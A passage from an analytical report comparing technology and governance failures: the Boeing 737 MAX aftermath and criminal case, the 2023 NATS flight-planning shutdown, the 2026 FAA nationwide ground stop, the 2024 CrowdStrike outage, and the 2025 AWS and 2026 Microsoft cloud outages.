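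The House committee concluded that if an aircraft that met the rules could crash twice in five months, the rules were inadequate. But whether the aircraft did meet the rules is open to question. The NTSB pointed out that federal regulations require manufacturers to analyse the warnings a crew will receive and the action it must take. Boeing also required that MCAS "not interfere with dive recovery", but a senior Boeing engineer admitted to Congress that MCAS had put the aircraft into a dive from which the crews could not recover.

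### What governance explains that the design does not

The label "governance failure" fits this case less well than Two Sigma's. A well-designed MCAS would not have caused either crash. Its commands were model errors, not a software defect. An engineer could reasonably conclude that one sensor should never control a powerful function.

Comparing the MAX's two sensors would almost certainly have prevented both crashes, because only one sensor was giving false readings each time. The missing control was an ordinary one, since Boeing had used two sensors on the tanker. Citigroup's London desk similarly lacked an order limit that its New York desk already had.

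The design error that made the aircraft dangerous survived even though Boeing's engineers had identified both the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated activations before certification. The 2016 redesign was a failure of change control, because Boeing made MCAS four times as powerful without repeating the failure analysis or updating the FAA's main documents. Each group then had different information about MCAS. Test engineers knew that a pilot had responded slowly, senior managers knew about the redesign, and the FAA official who dealt with the manual knew about neither.

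Closer FAA oversight might not have stopped the design. Bahrami told the committee's staff that the single sensor and the missing risk assessment did not raise serious red flags for him, because the aircraft's design relied on pilots to intervene. FAA engineers who shared his view might have approved MCAS even with full information. The international expert panel thought a closer review would probably have exposed the danger, but its members already knew about the two crashes.

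The second crash is stronger evidence of a governance failure than the first. By November 2018, Boeing and the FAA knew that one bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft then, but did not do so until after the second crash had killed 157 people. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, because the FAA's own estimate made the short-term risk look small. But the FAA knew enough to see that the estimate assumed pilots would respond far better than they had so far.

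### The 2020 law

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act.

The law still allows the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers, but on stricter terms. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that could change an aircraft's flight path, and the FAA must check any assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates a finding that depends on them. The FAA must also approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. These provisions address the problems with MCAS quite directly, but they still depend on FAA staff recognising doubtful assumptions.

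The law took years to put into practice. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture. The FAA issued a rule requiring manufacturers to run formal safety management systems that April, and new rules on safety assessments in August.

The law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew. Two unfinished versions of the MAX lacked one, and Congress exempted them in the same month. In return, Boeing had to add a further check on the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings, and to fit both to existing aircraft.

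Boeing has also regained some of its delegated powers. In 2019 the FAA took over the final inspection and certification of each new MAX. In September 2025 the agency allowed Boeing to issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks.

### The criminal case

The US Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. Prosecutors promised to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the agreement.

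Forkner was the only individual prosecutors charged. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the stronger version of MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and four months later the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In 2025 prosecutors offered to drop the case for about $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and safety spending. Many of the victims' families objected. O'Connor criticised the deal but concluded that he had no power to block it, and he dismissed the charge in November 2025.

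## Air traffic control failures in Britain in 2023 and the United States in 2026

At 8:32 am on 28 August 2023, a single flight plan triggered a software defect that shut down both the main and backup systems for processing flight plans in British airspace. Engineers took almost six hours to restore automatic processing, and the resulting cancellations and delays affected more than 700,000 passengers. Unlike MCAS on the 737 MAX, the system failed safely. Much of the disruption came from the time it took to reach someone who understood the fault.

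The main source is the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). NATS runs air traffic control over Britain, and the CAA regulates it. The CAA chose the review's four panel members, one of whom had worked for NATS for 20 years and then for the CAA for 19. But the terms of reference covered the CAA's own role, and the panel criticised both organisations. The panel's lack of legal powers was a bigger weakness. Airlines refused to help it survey their passengers, and NATS supplied an important finding only after the panel had finished its report.

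### Two places called DVL

Before a flight, the airline files a plan listing waypoints, the named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, adds more waypoints and sends the longer list to the countries concerned. NATS's processor then picks out the British part of the route for controllers.

The plan that caused the failure was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and it complied with international rules. The processor handled it in these steps:

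1. It found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace.
2. It searched Eurocontrol's list for the exit point, and rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan also contained a DVL, so the processor accepted it.
4. The DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain.
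5. The aircraft now appeared to leave British airspace before entering it. The processor treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself.

The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence lasted about 20 seconds. NATS had installed the backup mainly to protect against hardware failure, and it could not protect against a fault in software that both machines shared. Running different software on the backup would have been expensive, and neither NATS nor its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, knew of any other air traffic service that did this for flight plans.

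More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another waypoint, a known problem in the industry. NATS had told Frequentis Comsoft that the processor must handle duplicates. The programmers left out the necessary logic, and neither company's tests found the omission. The processor then handled more than 15 million flight plans before one met all the conditions for the failure.

### Why the system shut itself down

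Controllers use flight data to keep aircraft apart, so wrong data can be more dangerous than missing data. NATS told the panel that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, and that the safest response was to stop and alert an engineer. Controllers still had data because their system stores four hours' worth, which staff updated by hand. Nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure.

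Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the processor handled 700 to 800 an hour at busy times, so NATS had to restrict traffic.

The panel thought the processor should have set the faulty plan aside and carried on. Evidence that emerged after its report supports this view. In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it would have passed the plan to staff and continued processing the others. Frequentis Comsoft had rewritten the software in 2021 and left out the check that made this possible. NATS had not known that the check existed, so it could not have noticed its removal. The test weakens NATS's argument that shutting down was the only practical design.

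The Civil Aviation Authority had not audited any of the upgrades to the processor. It chose which changes to audit mainly by their effect on safety, so the risk of a shutdown that could strand hundreds of thousands of people but endangered nobody received little scrutiny. The team that oversaw NATS had also gone from three engineering inspectors to two after 2018, the year the processor entered service, although inspectors from another team could help.

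### Four hours to reach the manufacturer

The faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue in a separate system that fed messages to the processor. Whenever engineers reconnected the processor, it received the same plan and shut down again. Restarting the processor could not work until someone removed the plan from the queue.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both processors shut down, and the engineer on site begins checks |
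| 08:59 | The engineer tries restarting the software |
| 09:06 | First contact with a system specialist, on call at home |
| 10:12 | They agree that the specialist must come in |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts a design expert and begins full restarts, which fail |
| 12:39 | The manufacturer joins a call |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer explains how to isolate the plan |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
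| 18:03 | The last traffic restrictions end |

The engineers who staffed the site around the clock each covered 50 to 60 systems and did not know any of them in detail. Specialists worked on site on normal working days but were on call at home on public holidays, when NATS did no routine maintenance. 28 August was a bank holiday and, according to airlines and airports, one of the busiest days of the year for passengers. The specialist on call could not do a full restart remotely and took 95 minutes to reach the site. The system then could not readily verify the specialist's password.

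NATS estimated that keeping specialists on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. The panel recommended extra cover only for busy periods. A specialist on site would probably not have ended the failure without further help, because the full restarts did not work either. The specialist's journey to the site mattered mainly because NATS's procedure took its engineers through one level of support after another, with the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, last. Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that NATS's engineers could not reasonably have found the cause without its help.

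Automatic processing resumed 108 minutes after the manufacturer joined. If NATS had called at 10:12, when it became clear that remote repairs had failed, and the work had taken just as long, the system would have been back at noon, before NATS cut traffic from 360 flights an hour to 60 and then to 30. A call at 09:06 would have brought it back at 10:54, six minutes before the first restrictions took effect. These rough estimates are optimistic, because NATS's engineers had already ruled out several causes by the time they called, which helped the manufacturer find the fault quickly.

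NATS made decisions jointly during the incident, and the panel found that no single person was accountable for the whole response. Knight's staff had no clear instructions for stopping a system, whereas NATS's system stopped itself and nobody was responsible for ensuring that the search for a way to restart it moved quickly enough.

The engineers also lacked clear documents showing how the systems connected. In its own investigation, NATS called it "effectively impossible" to keep a complete map up to date and rated the lack of documents a minor finding, but the panel considered it a major one. The events of the day support the panel, since the solution depended on understanding how two systems connected, and the engineers knew these systems well separately.

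### Telling airlines and passengers

NATS was responsible for warning airlines and airports, and the airlines were responsible for looking after their passengers. NATS had told its chief executive about the failure by 09:50. It first contacted Eurocontrol formally at 10:43, and Eurocontrol announced the restrictions two minutes later. NATS held its first conference call with airlines and airports at 11:47, more than three hours after the failure.

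The travel company TUI had already learned of mass delays from its operations centre in Hanover at 10:04, and a group of regional airports had heard the news from the BBC. NATS's telephone conference system could not handle the number of callers. NATS closed its communications cell at 15:00, three hours before it lifted the last restrictions and several days before airlines had returned all their passengers.

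NATS argued that early warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented, for instance if engineers fixed the problem quickly. Airlines and airports strongly disagreed. They had an interest in blaming NATS, but there was little reason to delay the warning after 10:00, when managers met to decide which restrictions they would need if the failure continued.

The CAA estimated that cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of more than three hours about 95,000, and shorter delays at least another 300,000. Airlines had to offer alternative flights and pay for meals and hotels, but some told passengers to make their own arrangements and claim the money back. The panel could not establish how common this was and relied largely on interviews with 42 people.

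The failure cost airlines about £65 million, and the panel put the total cost at between £75 million and £100 million. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its performance targets, so it bore a small part of the cost of its failure, whereas Knight and Citigroup both lost large sums from theirs.

### The 34 recommendations

Besides better engineering cover, the panel recommended that NATS:

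- review how it tests software and which systems need backups with different software
- warn airlines earlier and update them often
- review how it keeps as much traffic as possible moving during a failure

The panel also wanted the industry to rehearse major incidents regularly. It asked the CAA to consider disruption as well as safety when selecting systems to audit, and to strengthen NATS's financial incentives to avoid such failures. It rejected making NATS fully liable for airlines' losses, which could have been out of proportion to NATS's revenue.

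Most of these recommendations are loosely worded. Every one addressed to NATS asks it to "review", "consider" or "reconsider" something, so NATS could comply without changing much. The panel dated its report 31 May 2024, but the CAA delayed publication until November so that officials could brief the government elected in July, according to the CAA's *Aviation regulator publishes independent review into August 2023 NATS flight planning system*.

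Within days of the failure, on 6 September, NATS (2023) announced that it had a solution to prevent "any possible recurrence". This was a filter that stops plans with the same combination of features from reaching the processor, but it would not necessarily catch a different kind of faulty plan. By the time of the panel's report, NATS had also moved its conference calls to Microsoft Teams and was considering better remote access and more support from suppliers. The industry had planned a rehearsal for later in 2024.

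The processor will remain in use for years. NATS planned to replace it and the main flight-data system in the 2000s, then in 2015, and now plans to do so in 2030. By then, the staff who know the old systems best will have retired.

### The defect and the delay

The harm would not have occurred without the defect, because a faultless processor would not have shut down. NATS had itself written the requirement for duplicate waypoints, so testing it was an ordinary control, and a thorough test would probably have exposed the omission. NATS and Frequentis Comsoft both replied that nobody could reasonably have foreseen this exact combination of circumstances. That is a fair defence of their general testing, but a weaker defence of how they tested a requirement that NATS had already written.

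Faster escalation to the supplier would have greatly reduced the disruption, but it is less clear that this was standard practice. The engineers followed NATS's procedure, and the panel did not establish how quickly other air traffic services call their suppliers.

### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

On 13 November 2026, a flood of data disrupted radar and radio links at 17 of the 22 US centres that control aircraft between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. The halt was the first nationwide stop since January 2023 and the second since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

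In its first account, which appears in Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, the FAA traced the excess data to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. L3Harris, the contractor that operates the network, had been installing a new router at El Dorado. The network recovered when L3Harris blocked both sites. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely.

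Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of the cancellations. A later Reuters report, published by BNN Bloomberg as *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026), put the total at more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers.

The FAA switched off a broadcast function on the affected routers and on about 60 similar ones. It then halted new installations nationwide (Revell, 2026, *FAA pauses router installations nationwide after tech issue caused Friday's ground stop*).

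### Conflicting explanations

Officials said within two days that L3Harris had been replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable when the router began to flood the network, according to *Who is L3Harris?* (Trapnell, 2026). The company and the government have since given different accounts of what went wrong.

L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that the recent switch to fibre had made the problem worse. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reported that the company has asked the manufacturer for a software change.

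The next day, FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that the trouble began on 21 October, when a technician failed to install the equipment. The contractor tried again on 13 November without realising that the main fibre line had a fault. Bedford said the technician forced the change through, which set off a "firestorm" of signals on a backup copper line, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

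Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told senators on 2 December that the equipment was not defective and blamed its configuration. *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell asked why it had failed after 68 successful installations. The earlier successes suggest that something was unusual at El Dorado, which could have been a faulty line, a technician's mistake or a rare pairing of routers. L3Harris was installing the routers site by site, but this staged rollout could not contain the fault because one site could flood the whole network.

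Each side has an interest in its own version of events. L3Harris faces claims that it broke its contract, while the government is asking Congress for about $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. The FAA first blamed the old network, not the modernisation programme, but Bedford later described the failed installation as part of that programme. An unnamed person told The Washington Post that investigators had reached no final conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), published just before the hearings.

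Duffy also admitted that the FAA had not supervised L3Harris closely enough. He has asked his department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, to investigate the company and review the FAA's oversight of it. His memo raised possible problems with testing before installation, quality control, monitoring and the response to the incident, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). L3Harris welcomed the inquiry but denied Duffy's claim that it had withheld its logs, saying FAA staff had been able to read them at its headquarters since 14 November.

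### Comparing the British and American failures

The US outage of January 2023 disabled the system that sends pilots notices about hazards. NPR reported that the FAA concluded contract workers had deleted critical files. By the official accounts, both American failures began when contractors altered a live system. NATS's processor failed on a day when nobody was altering it, but a supplier had removed a useful check two years earlier.

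The testimony so far allows a test of some of the British findings:

| British finding | American evidence so far | Can it be tested yet? |
|---|---|---|
| NATS did not catch a supplier's mistakes | Bedford said a technician forced a change through, and Duffy admitted weak oversight | Partly |
| The backup failed in the same way | Bedford said the flood spread from a backup line | Partly |
| NATS was slow to restrict traffic and warn airlines | The FAA halted departures at about the time the disruption spread | Partly, and the FAA seems to have acted faster |
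| Engineers called the manufacturer too late | L3Harris ended the flood by blocking two sites, but it is unclear when it identified them | No |
| Nobody had overall charge of the response | Unclear who directed it | No |

NATS had four hours of stored data and could keep traffic moving at first, while the FAA was losing radar and radio links, so the FAA's faster decision does not prove that it was better organised. Testing the findings on escalation will require a timeline like the British one, showing when staff first saw the flood, when they suspected El Dorado and who could order L3Harris to disconnect it. The disputed logs may contain some of this information.

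The two governments have also treated their contractors differently. The British panel found Frequentis Comsoft partly responsible for the defect but held NATS ultimately accountable for quality control. Duffy called the American failure "our vendor's error". By the British standard, the FAA would still be accountable, because it chose L3Harris to run the network and was supposed to check its work.

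## CrowdStrike, 2024: an update that customers could not delay

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its Falcon software, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services lost the use of computers they depended on. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most of the repair work took days.

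NATS and the FAA were supposed to check their suppliers' work, but CrowdStrike's customers could not check this change because the file went straight to their machines without their approval.

The main sources are CrowdStrike's own two post-mortems. The *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) came out five days after the outage, and the *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) followed on 6 August. Both are detailed and frank about the code, but by August Delta Air Lines was threatening to sue, so CrowdStrike had good reason to be careful in describing its own decisions.

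### What the sensor does inside Windows

Falcon puts a program called a sensor on each computer to detect and block attacks. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which has complete control over the machine. From there it can stop a malicious program before the program does anything. The Windows specialist Pavel Yosifovich told Channel Dive that ordinary software detects a new program only after it has started, which may be too late. The sensor's kernel driver also loads early during startup, so that it is running before most malware can run.

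The disadvantage is that a fault in the kernel affects the whole computer. If an ordinary program tries to read memory that does not exist, Windows closes only that program, but if a kernel driver does the same, Windows itself crashes.

### Twenty values for 21 fields

The sensor compares activity on the computer with patterns written by CrowdStrike's staff. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a template for patterns involving named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The template's definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

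For almost five months the mismatch did no harm. The early patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new patterns, one of which required something specific in that field. The crash then happened in four steps:

1. A checking program, the Content Validator, compared the new patterns with the template's definition. The definition listed 21 fields, so the patterns passed.
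2. The sensor received the file, and Windows notified it of activity on a named pipe.
3. The sensor looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20. It picked up whatever lay in memory just after the list and treated it as an address.
4. The address did not point to valid memory. When the sensor tried to read from it, Windows crashed.

The sensor's code checked that the address was not zero (a common sign of an empty entry), but it did not check whether the list had a 21st entry.

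A software defect caused the crash. Falcon also uses AI models to detect attacks, but they are separate from these patterns and were not involved.

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis has six findings, each about a missing or inadequate safeguard:

| Safeguard | Why it did not help | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that builds the sensor | It did not compare the number of fields with the number of values | It has done so since 27 July 2024 |
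| Memory check in the sensor | There was none for this list | A correction for customers, due by 9 August |
| Tests during development | All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests of every field without wildcards |
| Content Validator | It relied on the definition, which listed 21 fields | New checks, due by 19 August |
| Trial of new patterns on test machines | CrowdStrike had tried out only the template's first pattern | A trial of every new pattern |
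| Staged rollout | There was none for these files | Release in stages, with a pause after each |

Any of the first five safeguards would probably have prevented the crashes. A staged rollout would have limited them to a small number of machines.

CrowdStrike's summary attributes the crashes to the mismatch, the missing memory check and the gap in testing. These causes explain why an individual computer crashed but not why the failure reached 8.5 million of them. The finding on staged rollout is a single sentence that recommends the practice but doesn't explain why CrowdStrike had not used it. Neither review identifies who decided to go without it or records when staff first noticed the crashes.

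### Why older versions were no protection

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its sensor in stages, first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind, and could choose differently for different machines. A hospital might run the newest version on a few office computers and an older one on its wards, so that any fault would show in the office first.

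Pattern files, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, had none of these protections. They came directly from CrowdStrike's cloud service, and a customer's choice of sensor version did not delay them. On 19 July the office and the wards would have received the same file at about the same time. Any of those computers that were online and running sensor version 7.11 or later were at risk.

CrowdStrike treated the files differently because they contain configuration data, not code. Two Sigma had made a similar distinction when it locked the code of its trading models but left their parameters open to change. In both cases the data could change what the code did. Microsoft's certification programme had a related gap, because CrowdStrike submitted each new sensor version for testing with the pattern files of the time, but the sensor later received newer files that the test had not covered.

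Customers therefore lacked override authority over a change to their own machines. They had no setting to refuse or postpone a pattern file, and CrowdStrike did not promise release notes for these files until after the outage. They could have removed Falcon or disconnected their computers from the internet, but neither was practical for a hospital or bank every time CrowdStrike sent a file. The file that caused the outage arrived at 04:09 UTC, just after midnight in New York and shortly after 5 a.m. in London, when few office staff were at work.

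Most customers could not have judged whether the file was safe, because finding the fault required knowledge of the sensor's code. But trying the file on a few unimportant computers and waiting an hour would not have required that knowledge.

### Repairing machines by hand

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, which protected computers that connected later but did not repair those that had already crashed. The sensor had saved the file to disk, so when a crashed machine restarted, the driver loaded early, read the file again and could crash Windows before the machine downloaded a corrected version. Staff generally had to start such machines in recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

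Delta said it had to reset 40,000 servers manually, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*. If each reset took 15 minutes (an invented figure), the work would take 10,000 hours, or five ten-hour days for 200 technicians. Ten days after the outage, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

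Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected machines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported that this was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but large organisations with essential services are typical Falcon customers.

In the best-known estimate of the damage, the insurer Parametrix put the cost to US Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion. Gizmodo repeated this figure, along with Delta's own estimate of $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs and $50 million saved on fuel. Delta's figure is likely at the high end because it supports a legal claim. The total was probably well above $5.4 billion, since the Fortune 500 figure excludes smaller businesses, public hospitals and most of the world.

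CrowdStrike bore little of this directly. It recorded expenses of $60.1 million and $117.7 million for the incident and related matters in its two financial years to January 2026, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies*. It recorded another $18.1 million in the following quarter. The total of about $196 million is less than 4% of the Fortune 500 estimate, though it is after deducting expected insurance payments and excludes the packages CrowdStrike offered customers to retain them.

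### Speed against a staged rollout

CrowdStrike designed these files to let it respond quickly to new threats. A staged rollout would leave some customers waiting for the pattern that detects a new attack, and a customer who suffered that attack in the meantime could fairly complain that CrowdStrike had held back a defence.

A calculation with partly invented figures shows that this argument deserves to be taken seriously. Suppose CrowdStrike sends ten pattern files a day, and one file in ten years causes a disaster like that of 2024:

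- Ten files a day for ten years is about 36,500 files.
- $5.4 billion ÷ 36,500 is about $148,000 per file.

Delaying every file by an hour would cost more than it saved if it exposed customers to more than $148,000 of extra damage per file. The true threshold is higher, because $5.4 billion covers only part of the losses. But delaying a file that blocks an attack already spreading through hospitals could well cause damage above that threshold.

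The argument is much weaker for the 19 July file. That file was meant to gather information on possible new attack techniques, and CrowdStrike had been releasing patterns for the same template since March. An hour's delay would probably have done customers almost no harm.

CrowdStrike could send even an urgent file to its own Windows computers first. This fault would have shown on almost any machine that received the file, unlike Knight's, which was on the one server that its new code had missed. Programs use named pipes constantly, so a test machine would probably have crashed within minutes. If CrowdStrike had instead started with 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down. That would still have been a serious outage, and the other 99% would have been safe only if someone was watching the results and could stop the rollout.

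Letting customers delay files is riskier, because a customer who waits a week for every file spends that week without the newest protection and may never install it. Delaying makes most sense for machines whose failure would be worse than a slightly higher risk of attack, such as those in an operating theatre.

By the two-question test, this was a software defect that a governance failure allowed to spread. Faultless code would not have crashed, but a staged rollout would almost certainly have contained the harm. Staged rollouts were also an ordinary control, since CrowdStrike used them for its own software. It is less certain whether comparable companies used them for pattern files. In Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), SentinelOne said it had followed strict testing and deployment practices for years, but as a competitor it had an interest in saying so.

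### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike now releases each new pattern to a small group of machines and then to progressively larger groups. It collects data after each stage and can reverse the change if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where they receive pattern files. CrowdStrike also hired two outside security firms to examine the sensor's code and began an independent review of its quality controls from development to release.

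Microsoft began requiring security companies in its Microsoft Virus Initiative, a programme that helps them fit their products into Windows, to release updates in stages, monitor the effects and test how they respond to incidents. CrowdStrike said it had met all the new requirements. Staging therefore no longer depends only on each company's judgement, but Microsoft did not explain how it would check compliance.

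Another change, quick machine recovery, addresses the manual repairs by letting Microsoft send a fix to computers that cannot start normally. It is on by default in the home edition of Windows 11, but administrators control it on the professional and enterprise editions. This gives organisations the authority they lacked in 2024, but those that never turn it on may have to repair machines by hand again.

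The most ambitious plan is to move security software out of the kernel, so that a similar fault is less likely to crash the whole computer. Microsoft planned to give some security companies an early version in July 2025. Channel Dive later described the project as in its early stages and possibly years from completion. Software outside the kernel runs more slowly and is easier for malware to disable. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, which is working on the project, expects some functions to stay in the kernel. Staged rollouts will therefore remain necessary for a long time.

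### Delta's lawsuit

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, far more than any other US airline. In October 2024 it sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court, with claims including gross negligence, computer trespass and breach of contract. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta complained that CrowdStrike had not staged the deployment and had installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent.

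CrowdStrike's main reply is that Delta prolonged its own disruption. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both blamed the airline's outdated systems and its refusal of help. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice, while CrowdStrike said its chief executive, George Kurtz, had contacted Bastian personally and received no answer. Bastian also said that Delta relied more heavily on Windows than other airlines did.

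Other airlines received the same file and recovered sooner, which suggests that Delta's own arrangements helped prolong its disruption. But those arrangements do not explain the crashes themselves, which would not have happened without the file. The US Department of Transportation investigated the airline's slow recovery and closed its inquiry in 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

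In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta's gross negligence and trespass claims to proceed. On gross negligence, she cited Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error, Stempel reported. CrowdStrike's own technical account makes that allegation plausible. On trespass, CrowdStrike argued that its contract authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation, so that claim depends on how far a customer's general permission for updates extends.

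Judge Ellerbe narrowed the fraud claim, and Delta had already withdrawn its product liability and consumer protection claims. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presented the ruling as largely a defeat for Delta, while Stempel wrote that Delta could pursue much of its case. The judge decided only that the surviving allegations would support a claim if Delta proved them.

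CrowdStrike said in 2024 that its contract with Delta limited its liability to less than $10 million, or under 2% of the $500 million Delta says it lost. Courts are often less willing to enforce such limits in cases of gross negligence, so that claim is especially important to Delta. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management that negligence would be hard to prove on the public evidence, and that security companies' contracts usually exclude or cap such damages.

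The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike reported its results for the quarter ending in April 2026. A federal judge dismissed the shareholders' main lawsuit in January 2026, and in May an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by airline passengers. United Airlines is in a separate dispute with a cyber insurer, which argues that it owes nothing because third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

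## Amazon in 2025 and Microsoft in 2026: cloud outages spread by automatic systems

Amazon and Microsoft rent computing and online services to much of the world's business. Amazon's outage began late on 19 October 2025 and lasted about 14 and a half hours. Microsoft's began on 12 November 2026 and cut off email for millions of people for most of a day. Each started with a rare software defect, and automatic systems that normally keep the service running then spread or prolonged the failure. Engineers at both companies learned of the problems quickly and had the means to intervene, so missing governance explains less here than in the earlier cases.

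The main sources are the companies' own reviews: the *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* from Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud division) and Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026).

### How Amazon's software erased its own addresses

Programs find an online service by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that returns numerical addresses. DynamoDB is a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Its addresses change often as Amazon adds machines or hardware fails, so Amazon automated the updates to its DNS records.

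A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, independently put the latest plan into the directory, so that updates continue if one copy fails. On 19 October two Enactors collided. The plan numbers below are invented:

1. The first Enactor confirmed that its plan, number 100, was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusually long delays.
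2. The Planner wrote many more plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied number 150.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced plan 150 with plan 100. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor deleted old plans, including number 100. This removed every address for DynamoDB in Amazon's Northern Virginia region.

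Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply a new plan, so people had to repair the directory by hand. They traced the problem to DNS in 50 minutes and had restored all the addresses by 2:25 am Pacific time, just over two and a half hours after the failure.

### Recovery without a procedure

About four-fifths of the outage came after that repair. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, keeps a "lease" on each physical machine and must renew it every few minutes. Renewal requires DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring all night. When DynamoDB came back, EC2's management software tried to renew too many leases at once. Attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so customers could not start new servers.

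AWS acknowledged that there was "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies before they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines at 4:14 am. That approach restored the leases by 5:28, 74 minutes later. If they had known to use it at 2:25, they might have finished at about 3:40. A written procedure could have saved up to an hour and three-quarters, and perhaps more later in the day, because a shorter delay would have left a smaller backlog.

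The backlog caused the next failure. New servers went into service before their network settings had arrived, and they failed automatic health checks although nothing was wrong with them. Another automatic system then removed working capacity. Amazon's monitoring detected this at 6:52 am, but engineers did not switch off the automatic removal until 9:36. Amazon did not explain the gap of nearly three hours in its summary.

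In a smaller failure during the outage, Amazon's customer support site locked out legitimate customers. Amazon had designed the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass did not operate. The failure resembles the one at Citigroup, where −1 replaced a missing price.

InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage set off a debate among engineers about spreading services across several regions or leaving the public cloud. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. But some failures crossed regions. Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, relied on Northern Virginia to check certain users' credentials, and those users could not run queries anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half.

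### The defect in Microsoft's gateway

Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, pass through a group of gateway servers. In July 2026 Microsoft updated Windows on these servers, and the update contained a defect that caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource while other tasks wait. A server with more processor cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them can be waiting for the same lock. Under heavy load, requests piled up until the server stopped responding.

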